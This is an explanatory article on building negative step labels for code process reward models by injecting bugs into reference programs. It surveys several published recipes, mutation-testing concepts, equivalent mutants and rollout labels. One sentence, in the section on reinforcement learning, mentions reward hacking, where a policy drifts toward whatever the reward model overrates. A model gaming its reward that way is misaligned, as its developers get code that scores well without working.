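# Mutation-based negative step labels for code process reward models

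## What is a process reward model for code, and why does it need wrong steps?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution in the context of the steps before it. For code, the solution is a program, usually written by a language model, and a step is a line, a block or a function. The scores help a language model produce working programs. To learn to score steps, a PRM needs examples of both right and wrong steps, but wrong steps with reliable labels are hard to get. An easier way to get them is to change one line or block of a correct program, run the tests, and label the changed part as the wrong step if they fail. The label may be false, because different code after the change could sometimes still produce a working program. The injected bugs may also be very different from the mistakes that language models actually make.

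### One score or many

The simpler relative of the PRM is the outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the difference roughly as follows, with $p$ for the problem and $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ for the steps of the solution:

$$\text{ORM:}\quad r = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:n}) \qquad\qquad \text{PRM:}\quad r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$$

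The steps before $\tau_i$ are its prefix and the steps after it are its suffix. The PRM's formula doesn't include the suffix, so the model scores a line without information about how later code uses it.

When a forty-line program fails, a PRM is trained on the location of the fault, whereas an ORM is trained only on the fact that something is wrong and has to infer from many such programs where faults tend to lie. The best-known evidence that knowing the location helps comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a sample from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, and it beat the ORM however many solutions there were to choose from. Because the two models had different training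 data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the form of supervision, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

An earlier comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found little difference between PRMs and ORMs. On grade-school word problems, the final-answer error was 14.1% when a PRM chose among the solutions and 14.8% when an ORM did. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and theirs to scale. In their account, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the PRM's advantage appears when step labels become plentiful. If that is right, it is a strong reason to look for a cheap source of step labels.

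In code, the outcome usually comes from unit tests, which run the program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, so a code PRM is less needed than a mathematical one for catching right answers with bad reasoning behind them. That depends on the tests, however, and in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found faulty lines that passed every test their dataset supplied.

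Tests also provide the usual measure of a code model, pass@1, the share of problems that it solves with a single attempt. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ programs for each problem, count the $c$ that pass all the tests, and average over problems the quantity

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which for $k=1$ is just $c/n$. The experiments on mutation labels draw on a few collections of problems:

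- MBPP has 974 crowd-sourced Python problems, each with a description, three tests and a reference solution, meaning a known correct program.
- HumanEval has 164 original Python problems, with 9.6 tests apiece on average.
- APPS+ is a cleaned version of APPS, a larger collection of problems from programming-contest and practice sites, many of them harder.

### What the scores are for

Step scores can steer a language model while it writes. In the search procedure from *Let's reward step by step* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the PRM labels each new step positive, neutral or negative. The model keeps a positive step and moves on. Otherwise it proposes another, up to a fixed number of tries, and if all are negative, the search backs up a step and tries again. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that a more elaborate method, Monte Carlo tree search, did best on code as the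 computing budget grew. This method grows a tree of partial solutions and spends most effort on the promising branches. The same study found that a PRM trained on code had no significant advantage on code over one trained on mathematics, so a better benchmark score does not by itself prove that a PRM has learned much about bugs.

The scores can also filter finished programs. In best-of-N, the language model writes $N$ candidates and the PRM keeps the best, which requires combining each candidate's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, average the scores instead. The choice matters because one step with a score near zero brings the product close to zero, but among fifty good steps it barely changes the average. Ma and colleagues threw out every solution with a negative step.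 On MATH, with a PRM trained on human labels, this raised the share of correct solutions from 4.25% to 14.4%. Filtered solutions can also serve as training data for the next model.

The most ambitious use of a PRM is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model (the policy) writes programs and training makes high-reward programs more likely. Unit tests alone give a reward of 1 or 0, and only once the program is complete, so a policy that fails every attempt at a hard problem learns nothing from it. Dai and colleagues therefore add a PRM score at the end of each line, with a weight of 0.25 if the program fails its tests and 0.025 if it passes, so that the step scores count mainly where the tests are uninformative. According to Liu and colleagues, the case for PRMs is weaker here than in search or selection. Step scores are noisier than outcome rewards, and training can push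 the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates, which is called reward hacking. Bad labels are likely to do the most harm in this setting.

### Labels up to the first wrong step

The conventions for step labels come from PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected. It contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 machine-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no label.

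One reason for this rule was to keep the comparison between ORMs and PRMs simple. Both get the same information from a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the PRM also gets the location of the first mistake. The other reason was to limit labeling work, since a person who checks a solution without relying on its final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. Later steps are also hard to judge, because a line of algebra can follow correctly from a false line above it, and it is unclear whether to label such a line good or bad.

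Uesato and colleagues took a different approach to that question. Their annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. A step was a major mistake if the information in it was false, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. In school mathematics, a step that meets one of these conditions usually meets the other, but in code it often doesn't.

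### What counts as a step in code

Programs don't divide naturally into steps the way a written solution to a mathematics problem tends to divide into sentences that each make a claim. The line is the obvious choice, and Ma et al., Ye et al. and Dai et al. use it because newlines are easy to find and a line-level label locates the fault exactly. Zhang et al. object that some programs then have hundreds of steps, which take a lot of computation to score. They instead prompt the language model to divide its program into functions, with the main function first, and they score each function as a step.

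A step can also be a block of code, which is an intermediate size. *SecCodePRM* (2026), whose model looks for security vulnerabilities, splits code at blank lines and avoids making a fragment such as a lone `break;` a separate step. Larger units carry more meaning on their own, but a label on a forty-line function doesn't show which lines contain the fault.

The harder problem with lines is that many of them are neither right nor wrong until the rest of the program exists. Take a function that adds up a list of numbers:

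```python
def total(xs):
    s = 1
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s - 1
```

This function starts its running sum with `s = 1` instead of the usual 0, but it is correct because the last line subtracts the extra 1. With the usual last line, `return s`, starting from 1 would be a bug. Someone who reads only the first two lines can't tell which version they belong to, and running the tests doesn't help because half a function has no output to test.

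One solution is to judge the prefix instead of the line. A prefix is recoverable if it can still be completed into a correct program, as the prefix ending in `s = 1` clearly can. Dai and colleagues base their labels on this idea. Taken literally, though, this criterion makes almost any prefix recoverable, because later lines can overwrite a bad value or, in Python, redefine the whole function.

Liu and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for PRMs in general. Some labels record whether a step is correct in itself, while others record how likely it is to lead to a correct result, so models trained on the two kinds estimate different things. The two kinds of label can conflict for `s = 1`.

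### Where the wrong steps come from

Right steps are nearly free. Cut a reference solution into lines, and every line is a correct continuation of the lines above it. But as Ye and colleagues say, "Positive samples alone are insufficient", and the usual training objective shows why. For a step with label $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right].$$

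If every label is 1, the second term is zero, and the model minimizes the loss by giving every step a score of 1, regardless of the step's content.

The choice of wrong steps also matters. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current PRM. They estimated from their smaller experiments that this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions uniformly. The model learns little from errors it already catches. Even with this selection, negatives were scarce. Only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset ended correctly, yet about 73% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution typically has several sound steps before its first bad one and labelling usually stopped there.

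Negative labels for code can come from three sources. People can read a solution and mark the first mistake, as they did for PRM800K. A language model can complete a prefix several times, and the prefix gets a negative label if none of these completions, called rollouts, passes the tests. Finally, a rule or a second language model can change one step of a reference solution and keep the original suffix. If the tests then fail, the changed step gets a negative label, called a mutation label.

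*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice among such sources as a trade-off between fidelity and scale. Human labels are usually the most faithful, but they are expensive and some are unreliable. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of theirs because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Rollouts need no annotators, but Zhang and colleagues call the resulting scores noisy, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that they offer limited control over what kind of error appears and where. With a mutation, whoever writes the rule or the prompt controls both, but the error is no longer one the language model made.

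### The vocabulary of mutation testing

The method behind mutation labels, and most of its terms, come from a technique that software engineers devised to grade test suites. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) defines a mutation operator as a replacement pattern, such as one that turns a plus into a minus. Applying the operator at a matching place in a program produces a mutant, a copy that differs from the original only in that spot. The engineer then runs the test suite on each mutant.

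Changing `s += x` to `s -= x` in the ordinary version of the function above, which starts from `s = 0` and ends with `return s`, produces a broken mutant. A test that expects `total([2, 3])` to be 5 gets −5 and fails, which is called killing the mutant. If the only test checks that the total of an empty list is 0, the mutant passes and survives. Changing the line to `s = x + s` instead produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original for numbers, so no test can kill it.

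Mutation testing takes the original program as given and rates a test suite by how many mutants, or altered copies of the program, it catches. Step labelling instead takes the tests as given and uses them to judge each mutant. A broken mutant that the tests miss shows an engineer where a test is missing, but in step labelling it is a bug that may enter the PRM's training data as an acceptable step. Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in test grading because no improvement to the suite can catch them. In step labelling, they can serve as examples of another correct way to write the line, provided they can be distinguished from the bugs the tests missed.

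## How are bugs injected and steps labelled?

To make a mutation label, researchers run the tests on a reference solution with one step changed. If the solution has steps $s_1, \dots, s_L$ and $s_i'$ replaces $s_i$, the program they run is

$$s_1, \dots, s_{i-1},\; s_i',\; s_{i+1}, \dots, s_L.$$

The training record contains only the problem, the prefix, the changed step and the label. The original suffix is needed to run the test but is not included in the training data.

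Two recipes for Python programs follow this plan. Ma and colleagues change the step with a fixed rule, while Ye and colleagues ask a stronger language model, called the teacher model, to rewrite it. The recipes also give different labels to a changed step that passes the tests.

### Changing one operator by rule

Ma and colleagues published their recipe in October 2023 and describe it as the first use of a PRM for code. They took the problems, reference solutions and tests from MBPP and treated each solution as follows:

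1. Split the solution at its newlines. For each line, store a record with three fields: the previous text (the problem and all the lines above), the line itself, and the label "positive".
2. Parse the solution into an abstract syntax tree.
3. For each line, apply mutation rules to the matching nodes of the tree. Each mutant gets exactly one change, and one line can yield several mutants.
4. Run the unit tests on every mutant.
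5. For each mutant, store the previous text, the changed line and a label, which is "negative" if the mutant fails the tests and "neutral" if it passes.

A syntax tree represents a program by its structure instead of its characters. For example, the comparison `x <= k` becomes a node with three parts: the left side, the operator and the right side. A rule can swap the operator for a similar one and leave everything else alone, so the result is still valid Python, although it may crash when it runs. Replacing `<=` by text search would be cruder, since those characters might also occur inside a quoted string.

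The rules mostly change small operations such as arithmetic and array slicing, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this "limits the generality" of their dataset. They suggest adding more complex rules that change several lines at once, such as turning a for-loop into a while-loop. But a correct conversion preserves what the program does, so it would add more variety in style than in bugs.

Rules like these can produce many bugs even in short programs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which trains language models to find bugs and doesn't involve a PRM, applies a similar set to all 974 MBPP problems. Its rules swap comparison, arithmetic and Boolean operators, shift constants, ranges and indices by one, and drop conditions. The researchers kept a mutant only if it failed at least one hidden test and the reference solution passed them all. That left 7,358 bugs across 726 problems, or about ten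 per problem. Because mutants outnumbered reference solutions by about ten to one, the researchers had to repeat the correct programs until they made up half of the training prompts, so that the model wouldn't learn to call everything buggy. Line-level records are less imbalanced because a reference solution supplies one positive record for each of its lines.

### The recipe on a five-line function

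Suppose the problem asks for a function that counts the numbers in a list that are at most `k`, and the reference solution is:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, k):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x <= k: n += 1
    return n
```

The only test calls the function with the list `[1, 2, 3]` and `k = 2`. It expects 2, because 1 and 2 both qualify. A mutation rule now changes "at most" to "less than", so that line 4 becomes `if x < k: n += 1`. The mutant counts only the 1 and returns 1, and the test fails. In the format of Ma and colleagues, the reference solution and this one mutant give six records:

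| Previous text | Step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| problem | `def count_at_most(xs, k):` | positive |
| problem, line 1 | `n = 0` | positive |
| problem, lines 1–2 | `for x in xs:` | positive |
| problem, lines 1–3 | `if x <= k: n += 1` | positive |
| problem, lines 1–4 | `return n` | positive |
| problem, lines 1–3 | `if x < k: n += 1` | negative |

The two records for line 4 have the same previous text and differ by a single character. One is right and the other wrong only because of the words "at most" in the problem, so training on a pair like this pushes the PRM to relate code to the task.

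No record includes `return n`, which comes below the mutated line. It was part of the program tested, but the data don't label it as a good or bad step once line 4 is wrong. Labelling therefore ends at the injected error, much as the PRM800K labellers stopped at the first negative step.

If the comparison is changed to `x != k` instead, the function counts 1 and 3, returns 2, and passes the test even though the comparison is wrong. The line `if k >= x: n += 1` also passes, and it is correct. Ma and colleagues' rule labels both lines neutral, so the neutral label covers bugs that the tests missed as well as correct alternatives to the reference.

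Their search procedure falls back on a neutral step when no attempt is positive. In their math experiments, where people labelled the neutral steps, the PRM was poor at recognizing them, and they concluded that a search could treat such steps as either positive or negative.

### Asking a language model for the change

Ye and colleagues released a preprint on their system, PRLCoder, in February 2025 and a substantially revised version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Both versions instruct the teacher model either to mutate a step, rewriting it so that it does something different, or to refactor it, preserving what it does as far as possible.

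One example in the preprint is a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution compares the length of the list with the length of the corresponding set, which drops duplicates:

```python
# reference
if len(data) == len(set(data)):
# mutation
if len(data) != len(set(data)):
# refactoring
if all(data.count(x) == 1 for x in data):
```

An operator rule could have made this mutation, but the refactoring uses a different method, counting how often each number occurs. In another example, the reference solution uses the search pattern `'^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$'` to find lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and the teacher's mutation changes the first range of letters to uppercase. A rule for arithmetic or slicing could not make that change, because the pattern is a quoted string.

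The rest of the procedure is close to that of Ma and colleagues:

1. Cut the reference solution into steps. For each step, mask everything after it and label the result positive.
2. Ask the teacher to mutate and to refactor each step.
3. Put each rewritten step back between the original prefix and the original suffix, and run the tests.
4. Label the rewritten step positive if the program passes every test, and negative otherwise.
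5. Mask everything after the rewritten step.

The tests determine the label, whatever the teacher was instructed to do. A refactoring that accidentally breaks the program is a negative step, and an intended mutation that passes all the tests is a positive one. The two recipes therefore label a surviving mutant differently. With only the one test for the counting function, `if x != k: n += 1` is neutral under Ma and colleagues' rule and positive under Ye and colleagues'.

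A good argument for the second choice is that, in Ma and colleagues' data, every positive step is unaltered reference code and every altered step is neutral or negative. A PRM could lower its training loss partly by learning what MBPP's reference solutions look like, without learning much about bugs. A positive record for `if k >= x: n += 1` makes this shortcut less reliable, because the line differs from the reference and is still right. The drawback is that a bug the tests miss is labelled correct, whereas Ma and colleagues would have given it a weaker label.

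That puts more weight on the tests, so Ye and colleagues added to MBPP's tests for the preprint. They gave the teacher each program with its existing tests and asked for "a new test case to achieve full path coverage", meaning that the tests together run every route through the code. They then ran the new tests to check them. For a function that decides whether a number is prime, the existing tests used 13, 7 and −1010, and none of them reached the line that returns `False` when the function finds a divisor. The added test uses 6, which reaches that line.

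But more coverage doesn't guarantee a correct label. The only test for the counting function runs every line and takes both branches of the condition, yet `x != k` survives it. A test with the same list and `k = 3` would kill that mutant, since the reference returns 3 and the mutant returns 2. In the prime-number example, the fault is in MBPP's own solution, which returns an answer after trying only the divisor 2 and so accepts 9 as a prime. Neither the old tests nor the new one reveals this.

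### From lines of MBPP to blocks of APPS+

For the preprint, Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a code model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the teacher. They built the step labels from 374 MBPP problems, one line at a time, and kept the other 600 for reinforcement learning, validation and testing. The labelled steps came to:

| Part of the dataset | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
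| Training | 3,469 | 2,674 |
| Validation | 632 | 507 |
| Test | 631 | 488 |

The positives include both original lines and rewritten lines that passed the tests, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many of each. There are 3,669 negatives, or roughly ten per problem, about as many as the operator rules in *Honesty Is a Race* produce. A teacher model apparently doesn't produce many more bugs per program than a good set of rules, at least as Ye and colleagues used it, so the reason to use one has to be the variety of its edits. About 56% of the training examples are positive, a smaller share than in PRM800K.

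The EMNLP version keeps the same idea but changes nearly all of the setup. The problems come from APPS+, which has 2,889 introductory, 3,952 interview-level and 572 competition problems, about half of them for training. The teacher is DeepSeek-R1, which is from the same company and reasons at length before it answers. A step can now be a block as well as a line. APPS+ marks where each statement block in a solution begins and ends, so Ye and colleagues didn't need their own rule for finding blocks.

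They also prepared the reference solutions by making the indentation uniform, checking that every solution passed its tests, and revising about 20 that listed cases instead of computing them. One of these, for a problem on integer partitions, went through the combinations for each positive integer in turn. They call such solutions unsuitable but don't explain why, probably because each line in such a list matters for only one input. A change to that line would then go undetected unless a test used that input.

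The labels in this version are "chosen" and "rejected" instead of "positive" and "negative", because the data have a second use. Besides training a PRM, Ye and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs of better and worse continuations without a separate reward model. If $d$ is the shared context and $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the chosen and rejected steps, DPO models the probability that the chosen step is the better one as

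$$P(w_c \succ w_r \mid d) = \sigma\big(r(d, w_c) - r(d, w_r)\big), \qquad r(d,w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid d)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward $r$ is high when training has made a step more likely than it was in the frozen copy. For the counting function, $d$ would be the problem and lines 1–3, and the two versions of line 4 would be $w_c$ and $w_r$.

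Only the line-level data trained a PRM in this version. The block-level data was used for DPO, so any benefit from blocks there is evidence about mutation labels, not PRMs. Ye and colleagues say they prefer blocks because many single lines are unimportant and disturb the reward model's training, and because lines near the end of a long program have such long prefixes that the model has trouble assigning the reward correctly. For comparison, they also had the teacher mutate and refactor entire solutions to create training data for an ORM.

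### Whose code comes before the error?

In both recipes, every training prefix is reference text, and an altered step always comes last in its record. The PRM therefore never trains on a step that follows an error or a correct but unusual line. In use, it scores programs that a language model wrote, which follow that model's naming and layout habits and may contain an undetected mistake several lines before the step being scored.

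Rollout labels avoid this mismatch. Dai and colleagues start from programs that the language model itself generated and use binary search to look for the point where each one goes wrong. They cut the program at a middle line, get a rollout label for the prefix, and move the cut later if the label is positive or earlier if it is negative. Every cut requires a batch of new completions, whereas a mutation label needs a single run of the tests.

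Bugs can also be injected into a model's own code. *CAPER* (Ban, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each step is a top-level clause, such as the part of a query that selects columns or the part that filters rows. A language model writes one query for each training question. If the query returns the same result as the reference query, *CAPER* parses it into a syntax tree and mutates one or more nodes. It keeps a mutated query only if its result differs from that of the original. The original clause then counts as better than the mutated one, given the same preceding clauses, which the model wrote.

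Ban and colleagues also use the model's failed queries, which adds real model errors to the injected ones. They find the first clause that differs from the reference query, replace it with the reference clause, and label the model's clause as the worse of the two. The two sources together yield more than 90,000 pairs. The check on repaired queries is weaker. A repaired query must be valid and run, but Ban and colleagues don't state that it must return the right result, so a clause that differs harmlessly from the reference could still be labelled as worse.

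They also try to grade how serious an error is. A node in the syntax tree at distance $d$ from the faulty node gets a penalty of

$$-\alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_d^2}\right)$$

if it is the faulty node itself or lies above it in the same clause, and no penalty otherwise. Here $\alpha$ is the largest penalty and $\sigma_d$ sets how fast it fades. The clause takes the heaviest penalty among its nodes, and the size of that penalty, $\delta$, gives the pair a weight of $1 + \delta/\alpha$ in training. For injected bugs, this grading has no effect. The mutated node is always in the clause, at distance zero from itself, so $\delta$ always equals $\alpha$ and every pair has a weight of 2. A swapped comparison and a badly mangled join count the same.

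Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues (2026), in *StepPRM-RTL*, train a PRM for Verilog and VHDL, two languages for describing digital circuits. They break each reference design into steps, each pairing a short rationale with a code edit, and train the PRM to prefer the reference step over an alternative produced by a language model or a syntactic mutation. They don't run a simulation to confirm that the alternative is worse, on the grounds that this kind of code can be verified only when it is complete. But restoring the original suffix, as Ye and colleagues do, gives a complete program, so the same method should in principle work for circuits that come with a test suite.

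A second part of their training objective uses a numerical target for each step,

$$y_t = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the step comes from the reference}] + (1-\alpha)\, A(c_t, c^*),$$

where $A$ measures how closely the partial design $c_t$ matches the finished reference $c^*$ in structure, and $\alpha$ here is a weight between 0 and 1. Both parts of the formula reward similarity to the reference. Even an equivalent mutant would count as a worse step.

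That gives four different treatments of a changed step that does no detectable harm:

| Recipe | What makes the change | Prefix | Tests or result reveal a fault | No fault revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | operator rule | reference | negative | neutral |
| Ye and colleagues | teacher model | reference | negative | positive |
| Ban and colleagues, injected bugs | syntax-tree rule | model's own query | worse of a pair | discarded |
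| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | language model or syntactic mutation | reference, initially | worse of a pair (no test run) | worse of a pair (no test run) |

Discarding is the most cautious choice because it keeps undetected bugs out of the positives, but it also removes the correct alternatives that Ye and colleagues ask their teacher to write.

Some code PRMs get their negative steps without injecting bugs. *SecCodePRM* starts from functions with known security vulnerabilities, so its bugs are real ones from existing software. Where a corrected version exists, it uses the difference between the two versions to label individual blocks. Otherwise, every block starts with the label of the whole function, so a harmless block in a vulnerable function can start with a negative label. Mutation labels are meant to prevent this kind of location error.

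## Is the mutated line really the first wrong step?

When a mutant fails its tests, the changed line caused the failure, because the program passed before the change and nothing else is different. But a PRM scores a line without the code that follows it, and a line that breaks one program can be correct in another that continues differently. Whether the mutated line is the first wrong step therefore depends on what "wrong" means for a line when the rest of the program has not been written.

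### Two standards for a wrong step

Let $s_{<i}$ and $s_{>i}$ be the reference steps before and after step $i$, and let $s_i'$ be the changed step. Let $T$ be 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other program. The two standards are

$$M = T(s_{<i},\, s_i',\, s_{>i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \max_{u}\; T(s_{<i},\, s_i',\, u),$$

where $u$ ranges over all possible suffixes. Under the mutation standard, the changed step is right if $M = 1$, meaning that the program passes with its original suffix. Under the recoverability standard, it is right if $R = 1$, meaning that at least one suffix makes the program pass.

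If $M = 1$, then $R = 1$ as well, because the original suffix is one of the candidates for $u$. The reverse doesn't hold, since another suffix may succeed where the original one fails. A step with a positive mutation label is therefore always recoverable under the tests, but a step with a negative label may be recoverable too.

In a failing mutant, the first wrong step, meaning the first line that makes the prefix unrecoverable, is either the changed line or a line below it. Every prefix that ends above the changed line is reference code, and the rest of the reference solution completes it. If the first wrong step is below the changed line, it is an unaltered line of the reference solution, which the recipes for mutation labels never label negative.

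Both standards depend on the tests, so if the tests miss a bug, $M$ and $R$ can both be 1 for a program that fails on other inputs. Weak tests therefore make some positive mutation labels false, in addition to the negative labels that the fixed suffix makes false.

### Four edits to the counting function

The function that counts the numbers up to `k` shows both weaknesses:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, k):
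    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x <= k: n += 1
    return n
```

The labels below follow the rule of Ye and colleagues, in which a changed line is positive if the program passes every test.

| Changed line | Test | Result with the original suffix | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n = 1` | `[1, 2, 3]`, `k = 2` | returns 3 instead of 2 | negative | ending with `return n - 1` would rescue it |
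| `count = 0` | `[1, 2, 3]`, `k = 2` | crashes at line 4 | negative | the line is fine, but the suffix uses the old name |
| `if x < k: n += 1` | `[1, 5]`, `k = 3` | returns 1, as expected | positive | the program is wrong whenever a number equals `k` |
| `if x <= k: n -= -1` | any | same as the reference | positive | the label is true, but no set of tests can prove it |

Both negative labels are false under the recoverability standard, but the one on `count = 0` is more harmful. A language model that has written `n = 1` will often finish with the usual `return n`, and its program will fail. A low score for `n = 1` is therefore reasonable, even though later code could still correct it. A model that has written `count = 0` will almost certainly go on to use `count`, so a low score for that line penalizes only the choice of name.

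A mutation label can be seen as a rollout label based on a single completion, which is always the original suffix. That suffix was written to follow the original line, so it doesn't adjust for the change. The label is most misleading when any sensible continuation would adjust, as with a new variable name, a set in place of a list, or counting from 1 instead of 0.

The label is also on the wrong line. With `n = 1`, the program stays recoverable until `return n`, three lines below the change. With `count = 0`, it stays recoverable until line 4, where Python tries to add 1 to a variable that has no value. After those lines, only redefining the whole function can fix the program. Under the recoverability standard, the changed line would therefore be right and an untouched line wrong.

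This mistake is more likely when a teacher model rewrites the line, because rules that swap operators don't rename anything. An easy precaution would be to reject any rewrite that removes a name the suffix still uses. Larger steps should also help, because most names introduced in a whole block or function are used only inside it, and fewer of its details have to fit the suffix.

### Are the survivors bugs or equivalents?

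The last two edits in the table both survive, but only `x < k` is a bug. A stronger test, such as the list `[1, 2, 3]` with `k = 2`, would expose it. The other edit, `n -= -1`, is an equivalent mutant, so no test can expose it.

As *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) points out, recognizing equivalent mutants is a case of deciding whether two programs behave alike, and no algorithm can do that in general. To see why, take any program `P` that needs no input, and suppose that `run(P)` runs it and ignores its output and errors. Now change line 4 to

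```python
if x <= k: run(P); n += 1
```

If `P` eventually stops, this mutant returns the same results as the original. If `P` runs forever, the mutant hangs as soon as some number qualifies. An algorithm that always recognized equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no tool can recognize every equivalent mutant, though some, such as `n -= -1`, are easy.

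Published estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites 4% to 39% of all mutants, and Gopinath and colleagues cite 10% to 40%. The share among survivors is higher because killed mutants are never equivalent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 800. Of the 200 survivors, half are equivalent and half are bugs that the tests missed, so a rule that labels survivors positive would be wrong half the time. If better tests killed 880, only 20 of the 120 survivors would be bugs. The published estimates can't be applied directly to a teacher model, which often rewrites a line in a way meant to preserve its behavior.

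Several techniques reduce the uncertainty without removing it:

- **Comparing compiled code.** An optimizing compiler for a language such as C will normally translate `n += 1` and `n -= -1` into the same machine instructions, which proves that they are equivalent. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), this method identifies about 30% of equivalent mutants.
- **Asking people.** *Cerebro* (2021) puts the error rate of human judgments about equivalence at roughly 20%. Some mutants are "stubborn", which means that a test could kill them but is very hard to find.
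- **Asking a language model.** *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language-model agent looks for equivalent mutants. The agent only has to save computing time, because engineers never see a mutant, just the tests that kill one.

Ban and colleagues avoid the question by discarding surviving mutants. *Cerebro* assumes that every survivor is equivalent to the original program, but only after running developers' mature test suites and tests from specialized generators. Ye and colleagues in effect make the same assumption for MBPP after running three tests per problem and whatever tests their teacher model added.

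### Missing lines

The recipes replace existing lines, but programs also fail because a line is missing. Suppose someone deletes `n = 0` from the counting function. The tests fail, yet every remaining line matches the reference. After the next line, `for x in xs:`, the program can still be completed correctly with a harmless loop body and `return sum(x <= k for x in xs)`, so that line shouldn't be labeled wrong. The program becomes unrecoverable only at `if x <= k: n += 1`, where `n` has no value. The same line should therefore be labeled positive after the reference prefix and negative after the prefix without `n = 0`. Mutation data based on reference prefixes never contain such a pair.

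Many omissions have no definite location. A function that ends with `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` crashes on an empty list unless an earlier line handles that case, and the missing check could go anywhere above the division. The recoverability standard at least gives a consistent answer. The division is the wrong step, because the author could have added the check at any point before it.

Mutation can imitate an omission if part of the step remains to be labeled. For example, a rule can shorten `if x <= k: n += 1` to `n += 1` and label the shortened line. If the steps are blocks or functions, a rule can also delete whole lines, since it can label the incomplete block or function.

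### Can later code rescue anything?

The problem with the recoverability standard is that later code can compensate for almost any line. Even `if x < k: n += 1`, the standard bug in the counting function, is recoverable, because the function can end with `return n + xs.count(k)`. On MBPP, later code can also redefine the whole function, because the tests call it after the program has loaded. This works unless the earlier code stops the program from loading, for example with a syntax error or an endless loop. Recovery is slightly harder in contest programs, because later code can't undo a wrong answer that the program has already printed.

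If nearly every prefix is recoverable, a PRM trained on perfectly accurate recoverability labels would learn very little about bugs, so the standard needs to limit which suffixes count.

One option is to exclude suffixes that undo the step. Uesato and colleagues' annotators did something similar when they asked whether anyone could reach the right solution without undoing a step. This rule handles redefinition but is hard to apply to smaller repairs. For example, it isn't clear whether `return n - 1` undoes `n = 1` or uses it, and running tests won't settle the question.

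The other option is to ask how likely a particular language model $\pi$ is to finish the program successfully:

$$V_\pi = \Pr_{u \sim \pi}\big[\,T(s_{<i},\, s_i',\, u) = 1\,\big].$$

A PRM estimates this kind of quantity when it serves as what Liu and colleagues call a value model. Redefinition now matters little because models seldom do it. The edit `n = 1` should get a low value, and `count = 0` should get about the same value as `n = 0`, which both seem right. But the label now depends on the model as well as the code. A line that sets up a clever algorithm may be a good step for a strong model but not for a weak one that can't complete it.

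### Rollout labels

Rollout labels, the main alternative to mutation labels, are better understood as a rough measurement of $V_\pi$ than as a test of recoverability. Dai and colleagues aim at the recoverability standard and describe their sampling as an approximation to an oracle that could complete any recoverable prefix. But a perfect oracle could complete any prefix by redefining the function, so its labels would be nearly useless. Rollout labels are informative because the model that writes the completions is not an oracle.

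At each cut of the binary search described earlier, the policy gets up to 20 attempts to complete the prefix. The search accepts the prefix if any attempt succeeds and rejects it if all 20 fail. Every line before the first rejected line gets the label +1, and that line and every line after it get −1.

Binary search makes sense here because recoverability can only be lost once. If a prefix is recoverable, so is every shorter prefix of the same program, since the removed lines can be part of its completion. The programs averaged about 16 lines, and at that length the search needs at most five cuts and 100 completions, whereas checking every line separately could take 320 completions.

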